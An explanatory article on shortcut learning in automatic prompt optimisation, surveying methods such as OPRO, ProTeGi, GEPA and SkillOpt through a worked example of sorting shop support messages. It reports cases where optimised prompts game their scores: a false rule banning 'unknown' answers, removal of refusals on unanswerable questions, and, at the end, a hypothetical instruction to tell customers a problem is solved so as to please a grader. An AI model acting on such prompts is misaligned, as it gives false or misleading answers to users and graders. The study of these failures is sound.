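# Shortcut learning in automatic prompt optimisation

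## What prompt optimisation does, and what a shortcut is

Automatic prompt optimisation methods search for the wording of a prompt, the written instructions that a large language model receives along with each input. People usually write prompts by trial and error, which is slow because small changes in wording can change the results a lot. On a set of school mathematics problems, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, measured 71.8% accuracy with "Let's think step by step." and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." An optimiser automates this trial and error. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface, and it produces plain text that a person can read.

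Optimisers score a prompt on a sample of solved examples, often no more than a few dozen. A prompt can score well because it contains a *shortcut*, which is a rule that works on the available examples through a regularity that is not part of the intended task. The term comes from research on image classifiers and other neural networks, but it also applies to written instructions.

### The common loop

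Two models usually take part. The *target model* carries out the task under the prompt, and the *optimiser model* reads the results and writes new prompts; one model can do both jobs. A *grader*, which may be a rule, a program or a further model, scores each output. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, fit the methods of the field into one cycle:

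1. Start with one or more prompts, either handwritten or inferred from examples.
2. Run the target model on a set of inputs under each prompt.
3. Score the outputs.
4. Write new candidate prompts in the light of the scores, the mistakes or written comments on them.
5. Keep the best candidates and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

The cycle gives an approximate answer, because it can't try every possible sequence of words. The examples can serve three purposes: a *training set* is used to write prompts, a *validation set* to choose among them, and a *test set* to measure the chosen prompt's performance once, at the end. Not every method keeps these sets separate.

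### Ways of writing candidates

In generate-and-select search, the optimiser model proposes whole instructions, and their scores determine which are kept. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, built Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced them. APE scores the proposed instructions on a small subset of the examples, discards the weak ones and evaluates the rest further. It can also ask for paraphrases of the best instructions, though the team found that this added little. In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the method of Yang and colleagues, the optimiser model sees the 20 best instructions so far, in ascending order of score, and three solved examples picked at random, but no explanation of why an instruction did badly. It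 writes eight new instructions at each step, by default for 200 steps.

Textual-gradient methods add that explanation. ProTeGi, introduced by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 examples and collects the mistakes. A language model then receives the mistakes four at a time and explains how the prompt could have led to them. These written criticisms are the *textual gradients*. Separate calls rewrite the prompt to fix the fault and generate paraphrases, and the four most promising candidates go on to the next step. *TextGrad*, by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), extended the idea to chains of several model calls. A model uses the evaluation of the final output to explain how that output should change, then uses this explanation to work out how the prompt should change.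 A last call revises the prompt. In the paper's prompt experiments, the loop ran for 12 rounds of three examples each and kept a revision only if it improved the validation score. Accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

The word "gradient" comes from calculus, and in model training a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers. These methods do not compute derivatives, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues present the word as a metaphor. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the metaphor by giving the optimiser model deliberately wrong answers. Training with real gradients computed from wrong answers should make a model less accurate. Melcer and colleagues found no significant fall in test accuracy on three reasoning datasets, although their comparison could have missed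 a modest one. They think this is most likely because the criticism mostly produces general advice on format and reasoning style, and seldom a lesson from a particular question.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) combines written criticism with evolutionary search. Its program, also called GEPA (for Genetic-Pareto), keeps a growing pool of prompts. In each round it takes a parent prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of training examples and gives the optimiser model the full record, including the target model's reasoning, its use of tools, the score, and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. The optimiser model uses this record to write a revised prompt. If the revision beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the validation set. A prompt can become a parent by holding the top score on a single validation example,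 even if its average is not the best. Prompts that lead on more examples are chosen more often. This selection method keeps different strategies in use. The validation set therefore influences which prompts are revised throughout the search, as well as which prompt is chosen at the end.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a skill file, a document of procedures and advice that an AI agent loads before it starts work. The optimiser model reviews failures and successes in separate groups and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. A cap on the number of edits per step keeps each version close to the last, since free rewriting can erase useful rules or overfit to a local failure. The edited file replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher on a held-out selection set. Rejected edits go into a list that the optimiser model consults before it proposes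 more. The finished files are short, between 300 and 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) after one to four accepted edits. With GPT-5.5 as the target model, they raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 23.5 points compared with using no skill file.

According to *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), prompt and skill optimisers of this kind all learn from task outcomes. This is practical because outcomes are easy to check, but it also means that two prompts that produce the same answers get the same score, even if the answers come from different rules.

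### Loss and the generalisation gap

Let p stand for a prompt, x for an input and y for its correct answer. The *loss* l(p, x, y) is 0 if the target model answers x correctly under p, and 1 if it does not. Where the grader gives marks between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 minus the mark. The average loss on a training set of n examples is

L_train(p) = (1/n) × [ l(p, x₁, y₁) + l(p, x₂, y₂) + … + l(p, xₙ, yₙ) ]

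and the expected loss on new inputs is the average over everything that the same source, D, might produce:

L_D(p) = the expected value of l(p, x, y) when (x, y) comes from D

The *generalisation gap* is the difference:

gap(p) = L_D(p) − L_train(p)

A prompt that gets 95% of the training examples right and would get 80% of new ones right has a gap of 15 points. Nobody can compute L_D exactly, so researchers estimate it on a test set. Some also measure the gap between validation and test performance. Agrawal and colleagues do this because GEPA uses the validation set to choose a prompt.

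The goal of prompt optimisation is low expected loss, which Zhou and colleagues express as the highest expected score over the whole population of inputs. A search, however, can only improve the average over a sample. Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy in OPRO, which has no validation set by default, was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. Most of the resulting instructions still beat handwritten ones, so a prompt with such a gap can still be useful.

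These formulas assume that new inputs come from D, but in practice they often come from a different distribution, Q. The loss that matters is then L_Q(p), and this *distribution shift* can make it large even when the generalisation gap is near zero. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines shortcut learning as learning a solution that performs well under the training distribution but fails badly under slightly different circumstances.

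### Eight support messages

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to sort customers' messages into urgent and not urgent, and an employee has labelled eight of them.

| | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 40718 still hasn't come. It has my daughter's insulin cooler in it and we fly tonight. | urgent |
| 2 | You charged me four times for order 40733 and my rent goes out this evening. | urgent |
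| 3 | The heater from order 40752 is smoking. What should I do? | urgent |
| 4 | Order 40790 is going to my old flat this afternoon. Please stop it. | urgent |
| 5 | Do you sell gift cards? | not urgent |
| 6 | How do I change the email address on my account? | not urgent |
| 7 | The new website looks nice, but the print is small. | not urgent |
| 8 | When will the blue kettle be back in stock? | not urgent |

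All four urgent messages contain an order number and none of the others does. The shop's *intended rule* has nothing to do with that. As an instruction it might read:

> Label a message urgent if the customer will come to harm or lose money unless someone acts today. Otherwise label it not urgent.

An optimiser model with only these eight messages to go on could just as well write the shortcut:

> Label a message urgent if it contains an order number. Otherwise label it not urgent.

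Or it could start from the bare request "Label each message urgent or not urgent", notice that the target model takes message 3 for an ordinary product question, and patch the hole with a *narrow rule*, an instruction that applies to few inputs:

> Label each message urgent or not urgent. If a heater is smoking, the message is urgent.

If the target model gets the other seven right without help, all three prompts score eight out of eight. Their training loss is zero, and a grader that compares labels cannot rank them.

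### Luck, narrow rules and shortcuts

A perfect score on the eight messages can mislead in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Selection luck* is a problem with the measurement, and the prompt itself may be sensible. Suppose the optimiser model writes twenty rewordings of the bare request, each of which would get 80% of the shop's messages right in the long run. The chance that a given one gets all eight validation messages right is 0.8 to the eighth power, about 17%. If the twenty results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 97%. The search then reports 100% accuracy for a prompt whose true accuracy is 80%. Actual rewordings tend to fail on the same messages, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect generally grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the validation set gets larger. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues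 (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, saw a similar effect when they ran SkillOpt on mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Over 20 checks against the same 50 problems, the selection score rose by 6 points, roughly what they would expect from the best of 20 edits with no real effect. The score on the test set rose by 0.4 points.

When a rule is too narrow, the fault is in the text. The sentence about the smoking heater is true and corrects the error on message 3, but it may not apply again for months. On new messages the patched prompt scores 80%, the same as the bare request. A looser patch, such as "If a message mentions a heater, it is urgent", would also misfile every message asking whether the shop sells heaters. Pryzant and colleagues report a real case in which a prompt was narrowed to fit one example. Their starting prompt instructed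 the target model to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round an AI system's protections. The model missed a message that asked about child grooming techniques under the pretext of a school project, and the rewritten prompt instructed it only to decide whether a message was related to child grooming.

Both failures lower the score from 100% to about 80% on an ordinary test set of fresh messages from the same source, so the score alone does not tell them apart. One way to distinguish them is to delete the suspect sentence and run the prompt again. If only the result for message 3 changes, the sentence was a patch.

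The order-number shortcut labels every message the shop receives, so it is not narrow. Whether a test set exposes it depends on why the order numbers matched the labels. They may have matched by chance. If half of all messages contain an order number regardless of urgency, the shortcut will match all eight labels in one out of 256 samples on average, and it will be right about half the time on new messages.

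But suppose the shop's website has one form for urgent problems with an order, which requires the order number, and a general form with no field for it. The regularity is now a property of the source, so if staff set aside two hundred further messages from these forms as a test set, nearly all of them will follow the same pattern. If the presence of an order number disagrees with the true label in 2% of messages, the shortcut's expected loss L_D is 2% and its generalisation gap is 2 points. The shortcut may even beat the intended instruction, which requires the target model to judge what might happen to a customer, a judgement it might get wrong 5% of the time. A larger test set from the same forms would only measure the shortcut's lead more precisely.

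Then the shop opens a chat window in which customers write whatever they like. "Someone is in my account and buying things with my card" contains no order number, so the shortcut files it as not urgent. "Order 41022 arrived, lovely wrapping, thank you" goes to the top of the queue. With invented but plausible figures, the accuracies might be:

| Prompt | The eight messages | New messages from the forms | Chat messages |
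|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Lucky winner among twenty rewordings | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Bare request with the heater patch | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Order-number shortcut | 100% | 98% | 50% |

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example with pictures. A network has to tell stars from moons, and in both the training and the test pictures the moons are smaller and the two kinds of object appear in different places. Shape, the number of white pixels and position all solve the task, so no test on pictures of that sort can show which rule the network uses. A standard network trained on these pictures used position, although people expect it to use shape. Testing on pictures that differ systematically from the originals does distinguish the rules. For instance, randomising the size of the objects makes a rule that counts white pixels fail.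 Choosing which difference to introduce requires knowledge of the intended rule, which the labels alone do not supply. In the shop's case, that knowledge comes from the staff, who know that an order number has no bearing on how soon a customer needs help.

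## How a few examples become a wrong or narrow rule

The eight support messages fit the intended rule, but they also fit many others. They differ in length, punctuation and subject, and any of these differences could match the labels by chance.

### How many rules fit eight labels

Suppose the optimiser model can describe each message by 500 yes/no features, such as "contains a question mark" or "mentions a relative". Assume that none of them has anything to do with urgency, and that each is equally likely to be present or absent in any message, independently of the rest. Like an order number that appears at random, each feature then matches all eight labels with probability 1/2⁸, or 1/256. The expected number of perfect matches is

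500 / 2⁸ = 500 / 256 ≈ 2

and the chance of at least one is about 86%. With thirty messages the expected number falls to 500 / 2³⁰, or about one in two million.

Rules that combine features are far more numerous, because the 500 features form 124,750 pairs. A rule of the form "urgent if both features are present" fits four urgent and four non-urgent messages by chance with probability (1/4)⁴ × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.12%, so roughly 154 pairs would fit by accident. About 16 more single features match seven of the eight labels, and an optimiser can give any of these a perfect score by adding an exception for the remaining message. Thirty messages, half of them urgent, would eliminate nearly all of the accidental pairs as well.

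The figures are only a guide, because real features overlap and are rarely present in exactly half of the messages. They show how many rules fit, but not which of them an optimiser model will write down.

### Regularities that more data preserves

Adding more messages removes accidental matches, but it does not remove the order-number rule if the shop's two forms produce the pattern. If 2% of messages are exceptions, a random sample of eight contains no exceptions 85% of the time, and a sample of thirty contains none 55% of the time.

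Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe how such patterns get into research datasets. One common task asks whether a second sentence follows from a first. Crowd workers write many of the second sentences, and they tend to produce ones that follow by deleting words from the first. Word overlap then helps to predict the label, although two sentences can share most of their words and still contradict each other. The test examples come from the same process, so a model that relies on overlap does well on them too. The survey mostly covers models whose weights were trained on such data, but because the pattern is in the examples, an optimiser that writes its rule in English can also pick it up.

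### What language models infer from ambiguous examples

When several rules fit the examples, language models favour some over others. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, the positive reviews might all be about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. They then tested both versions on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed, such as praise for a restaurant. Both generally used sentiment rather than topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to label the pairs as the standard task would.

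A cue that is easy to spot can override the meaning of a text. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four labelled examples in a prompt and added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to those with one of the two labels. They then added the trigger to test inputs with the opposite label. On a set of film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest of their six models, fell from 96% to 62%. Accuracy changed by only a few points when the trigger appeared in the prompt alone or in the test inputs alone, so the models had learned the link between trigger and label. In prompts with eight examples, one planted trigger lowered accuracy more than four did. Larger models often lost more accuracy than smaller ones, though on product reviews with the trigger sentence OPT-1.3B lost 50 points and OPT-13B lost 35. These models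 are now old, and they answered directly without writing down a rule.

Later studies examined rules that models put into words, which is closer to what an optimiser model does. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models three numbers that satisfied a hidden rule. For 89, 67 and 2, the rule might be that all are prime, that all are positive, that they never increase, or that at least one is prime. A model could propose further triples and learn whether each satisfied the rule. Models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and the models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Telling models to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

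*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests models on a similar game with words. The hidden rule might be "animals", while the three opening examples are all vertebrates. For nearly all of the twelve models, the current guess was narrower than the true rule in more than half of the test turns. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and proposes a trout, a crow and a horse will always be told that they fit, so it gets no evidence that the rule also covers beetles. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75% of the rules. In 92% of its failed games, it had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. Failed games run to the turn limit, which leaves more room for such guesses, so this figure probably overstates how much they contributed to the failures.

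The models in both games could get feedback on new examples. Most prompt optimisers have to work with the labels they are given, so even a model that looks for counterexamples has no way to check whether "Someone is in my account" should be labelled urgent.

### One rewrite, step by step

A guess of this kind can get into a prompt through ProTeGi, the textual-gradient method of Pryzant and colleagues. Suppose the prompt is "Label each message urgent or not urgent", and a weak target model wrongly labels messages 1, 2 and 4 not urgent. Those messages are about the late insulin cooler, the repeated charge and the delivery to an old flat.

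The optimiser model first receives the prompt and the three failures, with a request for reasons "why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong". The request assumes that the prompt is to blame. A careless slip by the target model, or a wrong label from the employee, would produce a list of reasons just the same. One reason might be:

> The prompt does not explain that a problem with a numbered order is urgent.

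This accurately describes these three messages. A second request repeats the prompt and the failures, adds the reason, and asks for an improved prompt. The optimiser model returns the order-number shortcut.

At this step the coincidence becomes a general rule, because the instruction applies to every message the shop will receive, even though the criticism was about only three. Melcer and colleagues found a real example in a criticism that went from the correct observation that the target model answered "unknown" too often to the claim that "unknown" should never occur.

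The new prompt labels all eight messages correctly, so the search keeps it. ProTeGi generates four reasons for each group of failures, and another candidate prompt may well contain the intended rule, but that candidate would only match the shortcut's score.

A later batch includes "Order 40811: could I have a copy of the invoice?", which the employee labelled not urgent. The current prompt gets it wrong, and the optimiser model explains that the prompt treats every order number as a sign of urgency. The quickest repair is an exception. After two more batches the prompt might read:

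> Label a message urgent if it contains an order number, unless the customer wants an invoice, asks how to clean the product or is leaving a review. Otherwise label it not urgent.

Each exception correctly handles the message that prompted it. The order-number rule made all the exceptions necessary, but it stays in the prompt because each request is for a repair to the current version. *TextReg* (2026) calls this accumulation of patches "rule narrowing".

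Rewrites printed by Pryzant and colleagues suggest that a coincidence can also enter at the editing step. In the case where a prompt for detecting jailbreaks became one about child grooming, the criticism was only that the original focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. Grooming was not in the criticism but was in the failed example, which the editing request repeats. In another case, the target model failed to recognise sarcasm in an Arabic tweet that called two named people stray dogs. The criticism was only that the prompt needed more specific wording and context. In the rewritten prompt, the question was whether a tweet was "ridiculing an individual or organization in a satirical manner", which leaves out sarcasm about the weather, for example. Both prompts were candidates from a single step, so a later comparison of scores could still have rejected them.

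*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt for answering yes/no general-knowledge questions after twelve rounds of edits based only on failures. The prompt tells the target model to define what counts as a "project" for each entity, with TV shows, films, specials and spinoffs as categories. This instruction presumably began as a fix for one question about an entertainer. The prompt also tells the model to check its conclusion against a known correct answer, which the model doesn't have.

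In the paper's opening illustration, accuracy under this kind of editing rises from 74.1% to 88.9%, then drops to 73.2% by the twelfth step, when the prompt is more than 1,000 tokens long. The loss is much smaller in the paper's broader comparison, where the version without a check for damage to easier examples finished 1.7 to 3.5 points below the full method on three tasks. On two of them, it still finished well above the starting prompt. The full method picks its final prompt from all the steps by validation score. If the reduced version did the same, it could have avoided the worst late prompts.

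A specific rule can still generalise. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for tagging financial terms with fine-grained categories, and a rule for telling apart two similar tags often helped with other tags.

### What the failures leave out

The target model might have labelled the invoice message correctly under the original prompt. The message would then have been missing from the failures that led to the order-number rule, although it was the one message that could have refuted the rule. A group of failures leaves out every example that the current prompt handles well, including those that contradict the optimiser model's explanation. The scoring step can catch the mistake later, but only if the scoring set contains enough such messages.

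Optimisation can also remove instructions that work. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) took prompts already tuned for GPT-3.5-turbo and optimised them further for GPT-4o, using an existing method that revises prompts based on their failures. Accuracy on questions about a table of penguins fell from 95.8% to 92.3% over 15 rounds, which they attribute to edits that overwrote useful instructions. However, further optimisation raised accuracy on a task about geometric shapes from 58.2% to 75.1%.

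Their remedy adds notes, drawn from successes, on which parts of the prompt seem to be working and should stay. In a separate experiment starting from basic prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, these notes alone improved accuracy on all five tasks, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their ablation, edits based only on correctly answered examples left accuracy almost unchanged on one task and lowered it by about two points on two others.

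The two results probably differ because the requests differ. Xu and colleagues asked for criticism even when the answer was right, which encourages the optimiser model to invent a fault. Davari and colleagues asked what to preserve, which has its own risk. They found that notes introduced in the first rounds gave worse results, apparently because the notes preserved weak prompts. Once the order-number rule is in the shop's prompt, it will be credited with nearly every success.

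An optimiser can also look at more of the data at once. In SAGE, Zhu and colleagues' system, AI agents write and run code that counts error patterns across all the results before any edit is proposed. A count over a thousand messages would expose an accidental match, and would confirm the order-number pattern if it came from the forms. Their benchmarks showed little benefit. SAGE scored 86.5% on translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, against 85.5% for a simpler search that saw only a summary of errors. On the tagging task, SAGE had the highest training accuracy but scored 76.5% on the test set, against 77.5% for the simpler search. These one-point gaps are too small to rank the two methods, given test sets of 200 and 441 examples.

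### When the arbitrary link is the task

It might seem that an optimiser should simply distrust odd rules. A test by Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Exploring Prompt Optimization*, published by the software company LangChain, shows why this would fail. The target model, GPT-4o-mini, had to solve a mathematical word problem and spell out the answer in one of five languages. The topic of the problem decided the language:

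| Topic | Language of the answer |
|---|---|
| Sports | Korean |
| Outer space | Arabic |
| Cooking | German |
| Music | English |
| Wildlife | Russian |

Neither the starting prompt nor the optimiser model contained an explanation of the pattern. Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn tried several optimisation methods with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as optimiser models, and most combinations barely improved on the starting prompt. GPT-4o and Claude found the rule with an evolutionary method that combined and varied whole prompts. Claude also found it when it could write down thoughts and criticisms before each edit. The reasoning model o1 did not find it with any method. Scores on the validation examples tended to jump in a single pass through the data, as expected if a prompt either contains the rule or lacks it. Even after these jumps, GPT-4o-mini never got more than 65% right, largely because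 it made mathematical mistakes.

In this test, "answer sports problems in Korean" is the intended rule. But if a company had hired five translators and happened to give the sports problems to the one who spoke Korean, the same instruction would be a shortcut, even though the data file could be identical. Which case applies depends on why the examples look as they do, and that can't be determined from the examples themselves.

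A preference for sensible rules, like the preference for sentiment that Si and colleagues measured, therefore helps with some tasks and hurts with others. It would steer an optimiser model away from order numbers in the shop example, but also away from the correct answer in the language test. Stronger models may notice more candidate rules, but they can't tell a convention from a coincidence from the examples alone.

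### What a written description adds

A sentence from the designer can supply information that the examples lack. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with a small arithmetic task. Each training example has an answer y and two inputs, y − 2 and y + 2, in that order. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example, so more examples of this kind would not show which rule is intended. But on the inputs 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The sentence "The output should be derived from the first input parameter, ignoring the other" settles which input to use, leaving only the arithmetic to be learned from the examples.

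If the shop's description defines urgency in terms of harm and lost money, and this rules out 495 of the 500 features, the expected number of accidental matches on eight messages falls from about 2 to 5/256, or about 0.02. Getting the same reduction from data would take six or seven more labelled messages. The description also rules out the order number, which adding more messages from the two forms would never do.

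Models don't always act on such a sentence. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model (adjusted its weights) on 200 examples, each preceded by the sentence, and then tested it without the sentence. Accuracy was 54.2% when the first input was the intended one and 51.6% when the second was, compared with 65.3% and 34.7% when the sentence was also left out of training. The team needed a special training objective to get above 96%. Prompt optimisation has an advantage here because the description can stay in the prompt whenever the target model runs.

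Si and colleagues tested the effect of adding an instruction to their ambiguous examples. In the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, naming the less usual feature raised the average share of answers based on that feature from 30.5% to 54.7%. The original version's answers hardly changed. Even the instruction-trained version continued to answer by sentiment when the instruction told it to use punctuation.

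An optimiser can also delete the task description. The jailbreak prompt in ProTeGi began with a definition, "an attempt by a user to break through an AI system's protections", and the rewrite about child grooming dropped it. What the designer wants appears nowhere else in ProTeGi's requests, so later rounds can't recover the definition from the prompt. It would be safer to keep the description outside the editable text and repeat it in every request to the optimiser model.

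The description helps when the optimiser model writes candidates, or when someone compares the finished prompt with it, but it does not change the scores. It also cannot cover everything, since a designer who could state the whole rule would have little need for a search. Arbitrary conventions are the easiest to leave out, because the people who follow them every day rarely think to mention them. If the shop files every question about gift cards as urgent because the one employee who handles them leaves at noon, someone has to write that down, or at least confirm that the pattern in the labels is deliberate.

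## Prompts that exploit the mix of answers, the grader or leaked answers

The order-number rule depends on what the messages contain, but a prompt can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the inputs. One answer may be right far more often than another, the grader may reward something other than a correct answer, or the answers may get into the prompt.

### A false rule that raised accuracy

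Melcer and colleagues found a clear case in Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying or vouch for each other. The model has to say whether each of three characters tells the truth, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is correct when the statements don't settle the matter, which is uncommon. When the target model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered "unknown", it was usually wrong.

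Melcer and colleagues examined one optimised prompt because it did particularly well. It told the target model that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and that any temptation to answer "unknown" was a signal to dig deeper. The statement is false, but it raised accuracy. They call this *prevalence hacking*, where a prompt gains accuracy on the common answers by telling the model never to give a rare one.

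The false statement came from a grader that had no access to the correct answers. In this experiment a second instance of Claude, the critic, marked each solution from 0 to 100 and explained the mark. The optimiser model worked from the critic's comments, while the correct answers served only to improve the critic's own prompt. The rule then reached the target model's prompt in four steps:

1. The target model answered "unknown" for every character in a batch of three puzzles.
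2. The critic gave one of these solutions a mark of 0 and stated that all three characters told the truth. In fact, the puzzle left the status of one of them open.
3. The optimiser model leapt from too many "unknown" answers to the claim that such puzzles are designed to have definite answers.
4. It recommended that the prompt should emphasise this, and the rewritten prompt did.

The first version of the prompt told the target model not to conclude "unknown" prematurely. Two rewrites later, the prompt contained the word "ALWAYS" and a claim that the characters named in the question always have a truth value that can be worked out.

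To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Melcer and colleagues divided it into eight sections. They ran the test set five times with each section removed and five times with each section alone. The third section, which contains the false claim about definite answers, made the difference. However, it also contains sound advice, such as assuming that a character lies and looking for a contradiction, and other sections repeat the claim. The experiment therefore shows which section produced the gain, but does not separate the effect of the claim from that of the advice.

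When the optimiser model saw the correct answers instead of a critic's comments, it had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right, so it typically wrote a softer instruction, such as to try several approaches before answering "unknown". This instruction describes the task better, but the target model often followed it only in part, gave up early and lost accuracy. A search that keeps the higher-scoring prompt will therefore tend to choose the false prompt.

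Trying more candidates also helped in this setting. In a follow-up, Melcer and colleagues compared 40 runs that accepted every rewrite with runs that tested one to five candidates per step on a validation set, with 15 runs for each number of candidates. The final prompts were clearly better with five candidates than with no selection, but testing one candidate brought no detectable improvement. The benefit seems to come mainly from having more chances to find a high-scoring prompt, and less from rejecting bad rewrites. If the highest-scoring prompts contain a false rule, a wider search is more likely to find such a prompt.

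### Why banning an answer pays

Suppose that a fraction a of a model's "unknown" answers are correct. A prompt that bans the answer loses all of these. On the remaining fraction, 1 − a, the model must now say yes or no, and it is right with probability g. The ban raises accuracy if

g × (1 − a) > a

A model that guesses between yes and no has g = 1/2, so the ban raises its accuracy whenever fewer than a third of its "unknown" answers are correct, even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

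Take 100 questions, each about a single character, of which 10 have no definite answer. The model says "unknown" to 8 of these and to 32 of the other 90, and it gets 50 of the remaining 58 definite questions right. Its accuracy is 58%. If a ban makes it guess instead, it loses 8 correct answers and gains about 16, which brings it to 66%. The ban fails when the mix of answers changes, even if the model's habits stay the same:

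| Questions with no definite answer | Accuracy with "unknown" allowed | Accuracy with "unknown" banned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 66% |
| 60% | 70% | 29% |

A test set from the original source would confirm the gain.

The shop could run into the same problem. Its eight labelled messages are evenly split between urgent and not urgent, but perhaps only 5% of all its messages are urgent. On a random sample of all messages, the prompt "Label every message not urgent" would be right 95% of the time. This matches the invented figure for the intended rule, but the prompt would miss every urgent message, including any about a smoking heater.

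Prompt optimisation can also make a model less willing to decline questions. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for GPT-4.1-mini on mathematics questions that lacked the information needed to solve them. On multiple-choice questions, the share the model declined to answer fell from 57.4% to zero, while accuracy rose from 24.8% to 42.6%. On school mathematics problems without answer options, the share it declined fell from 94.6% to 15.8%, but accuracy barely changed, from 1.1% to 1.2%.

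Declining to answer is sensible when a question lacks the necessary information, but a score that counts only correct answers gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong guess. Guessing among four options earns some credit. Even without options, when guessing earns almost nothing, the search removed most of the refusals because the score did not penalise wrong answers.

### Training on wrong answers

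The case of the banned answer comes from a broader set of experiments in which Melcer and colleagues tested how much the training examples matter. Besides the logic puzzles, they used expert-level science questions and arithmetic problems with made-up operators. Each run went through 30 training examples once, in ten batches of three. Some runs accepted every rewrite, while others generated three candidates per batch and kept the best one only if it improved accuracy on 50 validation examples.

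To corrupt the training answers, they replaced the correct option in a science question with the next one, made up random answers to the puzzles, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. They found no significant loss in any of twelve comparisons of correct and corrupted answers, which covered three datasets, two ways of writing the new prompt, and runs with and without selection. The lowest p-value, the probability of a loss at least this large if wrong answers did no harm, was 0.198, above the significance threshold of 0.0125.

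The result is better supported for the settings without selection, which had 30 runs each and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The settings with selection had only five runs each and a 12% chance, so those comparisons provide very little evidence.

If the gains come mostly from general advice, as the team suggests, an optimiser model should sometimes be able to improve a prompt without seeing any examples. When the team asked Claude to improve the prompt without examples, accuracy rose on the science questions and the arithmetic, but not on the puzzles. Feedback from examples raised accuracy further on the arithmetic.

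Leaving the answers out of the feedback lowered accuracy on the puzzles in the runs without selection, but oddly, wrong answers did no detectable harm. This may be because even a random answer to three questions usually includes a "yes" or a "no", which would discourage "unknown". Melcer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Wrong answers may do more harm in the validation set, which is used to choose the prompt to keep, than in the training set. In runs with corrupted training answers, corrupting the validation answers as well lowered accuracy on the arithmetic problems when the optimiser used textual gradients. This is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.024 against a threshold of 0.025, with five runs per condition, and the other direct comparisons found no significant loss. The effect is plausible, though, because a wrong validation answer directly rewards prompts that produce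 wrong answers, whereas a wrong training answer affects the prompt only through how the optimiser model interprets it.

### A hundred steps on thirty examples

Melcer and colleagues also ran the search for 100 steps, so that it passed through the same 30 examples ten times. Training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after the first. By contrast, when a model's weights are trained for many passes on so little data, training accuracy usually keeps rising while test accuracy stalls or falls. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the optimised prompts did not lead the model to reproduce them. There were five runs for each dataset.

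This is evidence that the prompts did not memorise their examples, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts such as the ban on "unknown", because such shortcuts would not produce a generalisation gap.

All of these experiments used one model, and results varied a lot from run to run. None included programming or tasks that require tools. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that optimisation with older models kept improving prompts over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step and so have less left to gain. If so, their own findings may not hold for later models either.

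### Prompts written for the grader

Suppose the shop also uses a language model to write replies to customers, and a second model grades the replies for helpfulness. The grader cannot see the order records. The instruction "Tell the customer that the problem has been solved" will probably raise the grades, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

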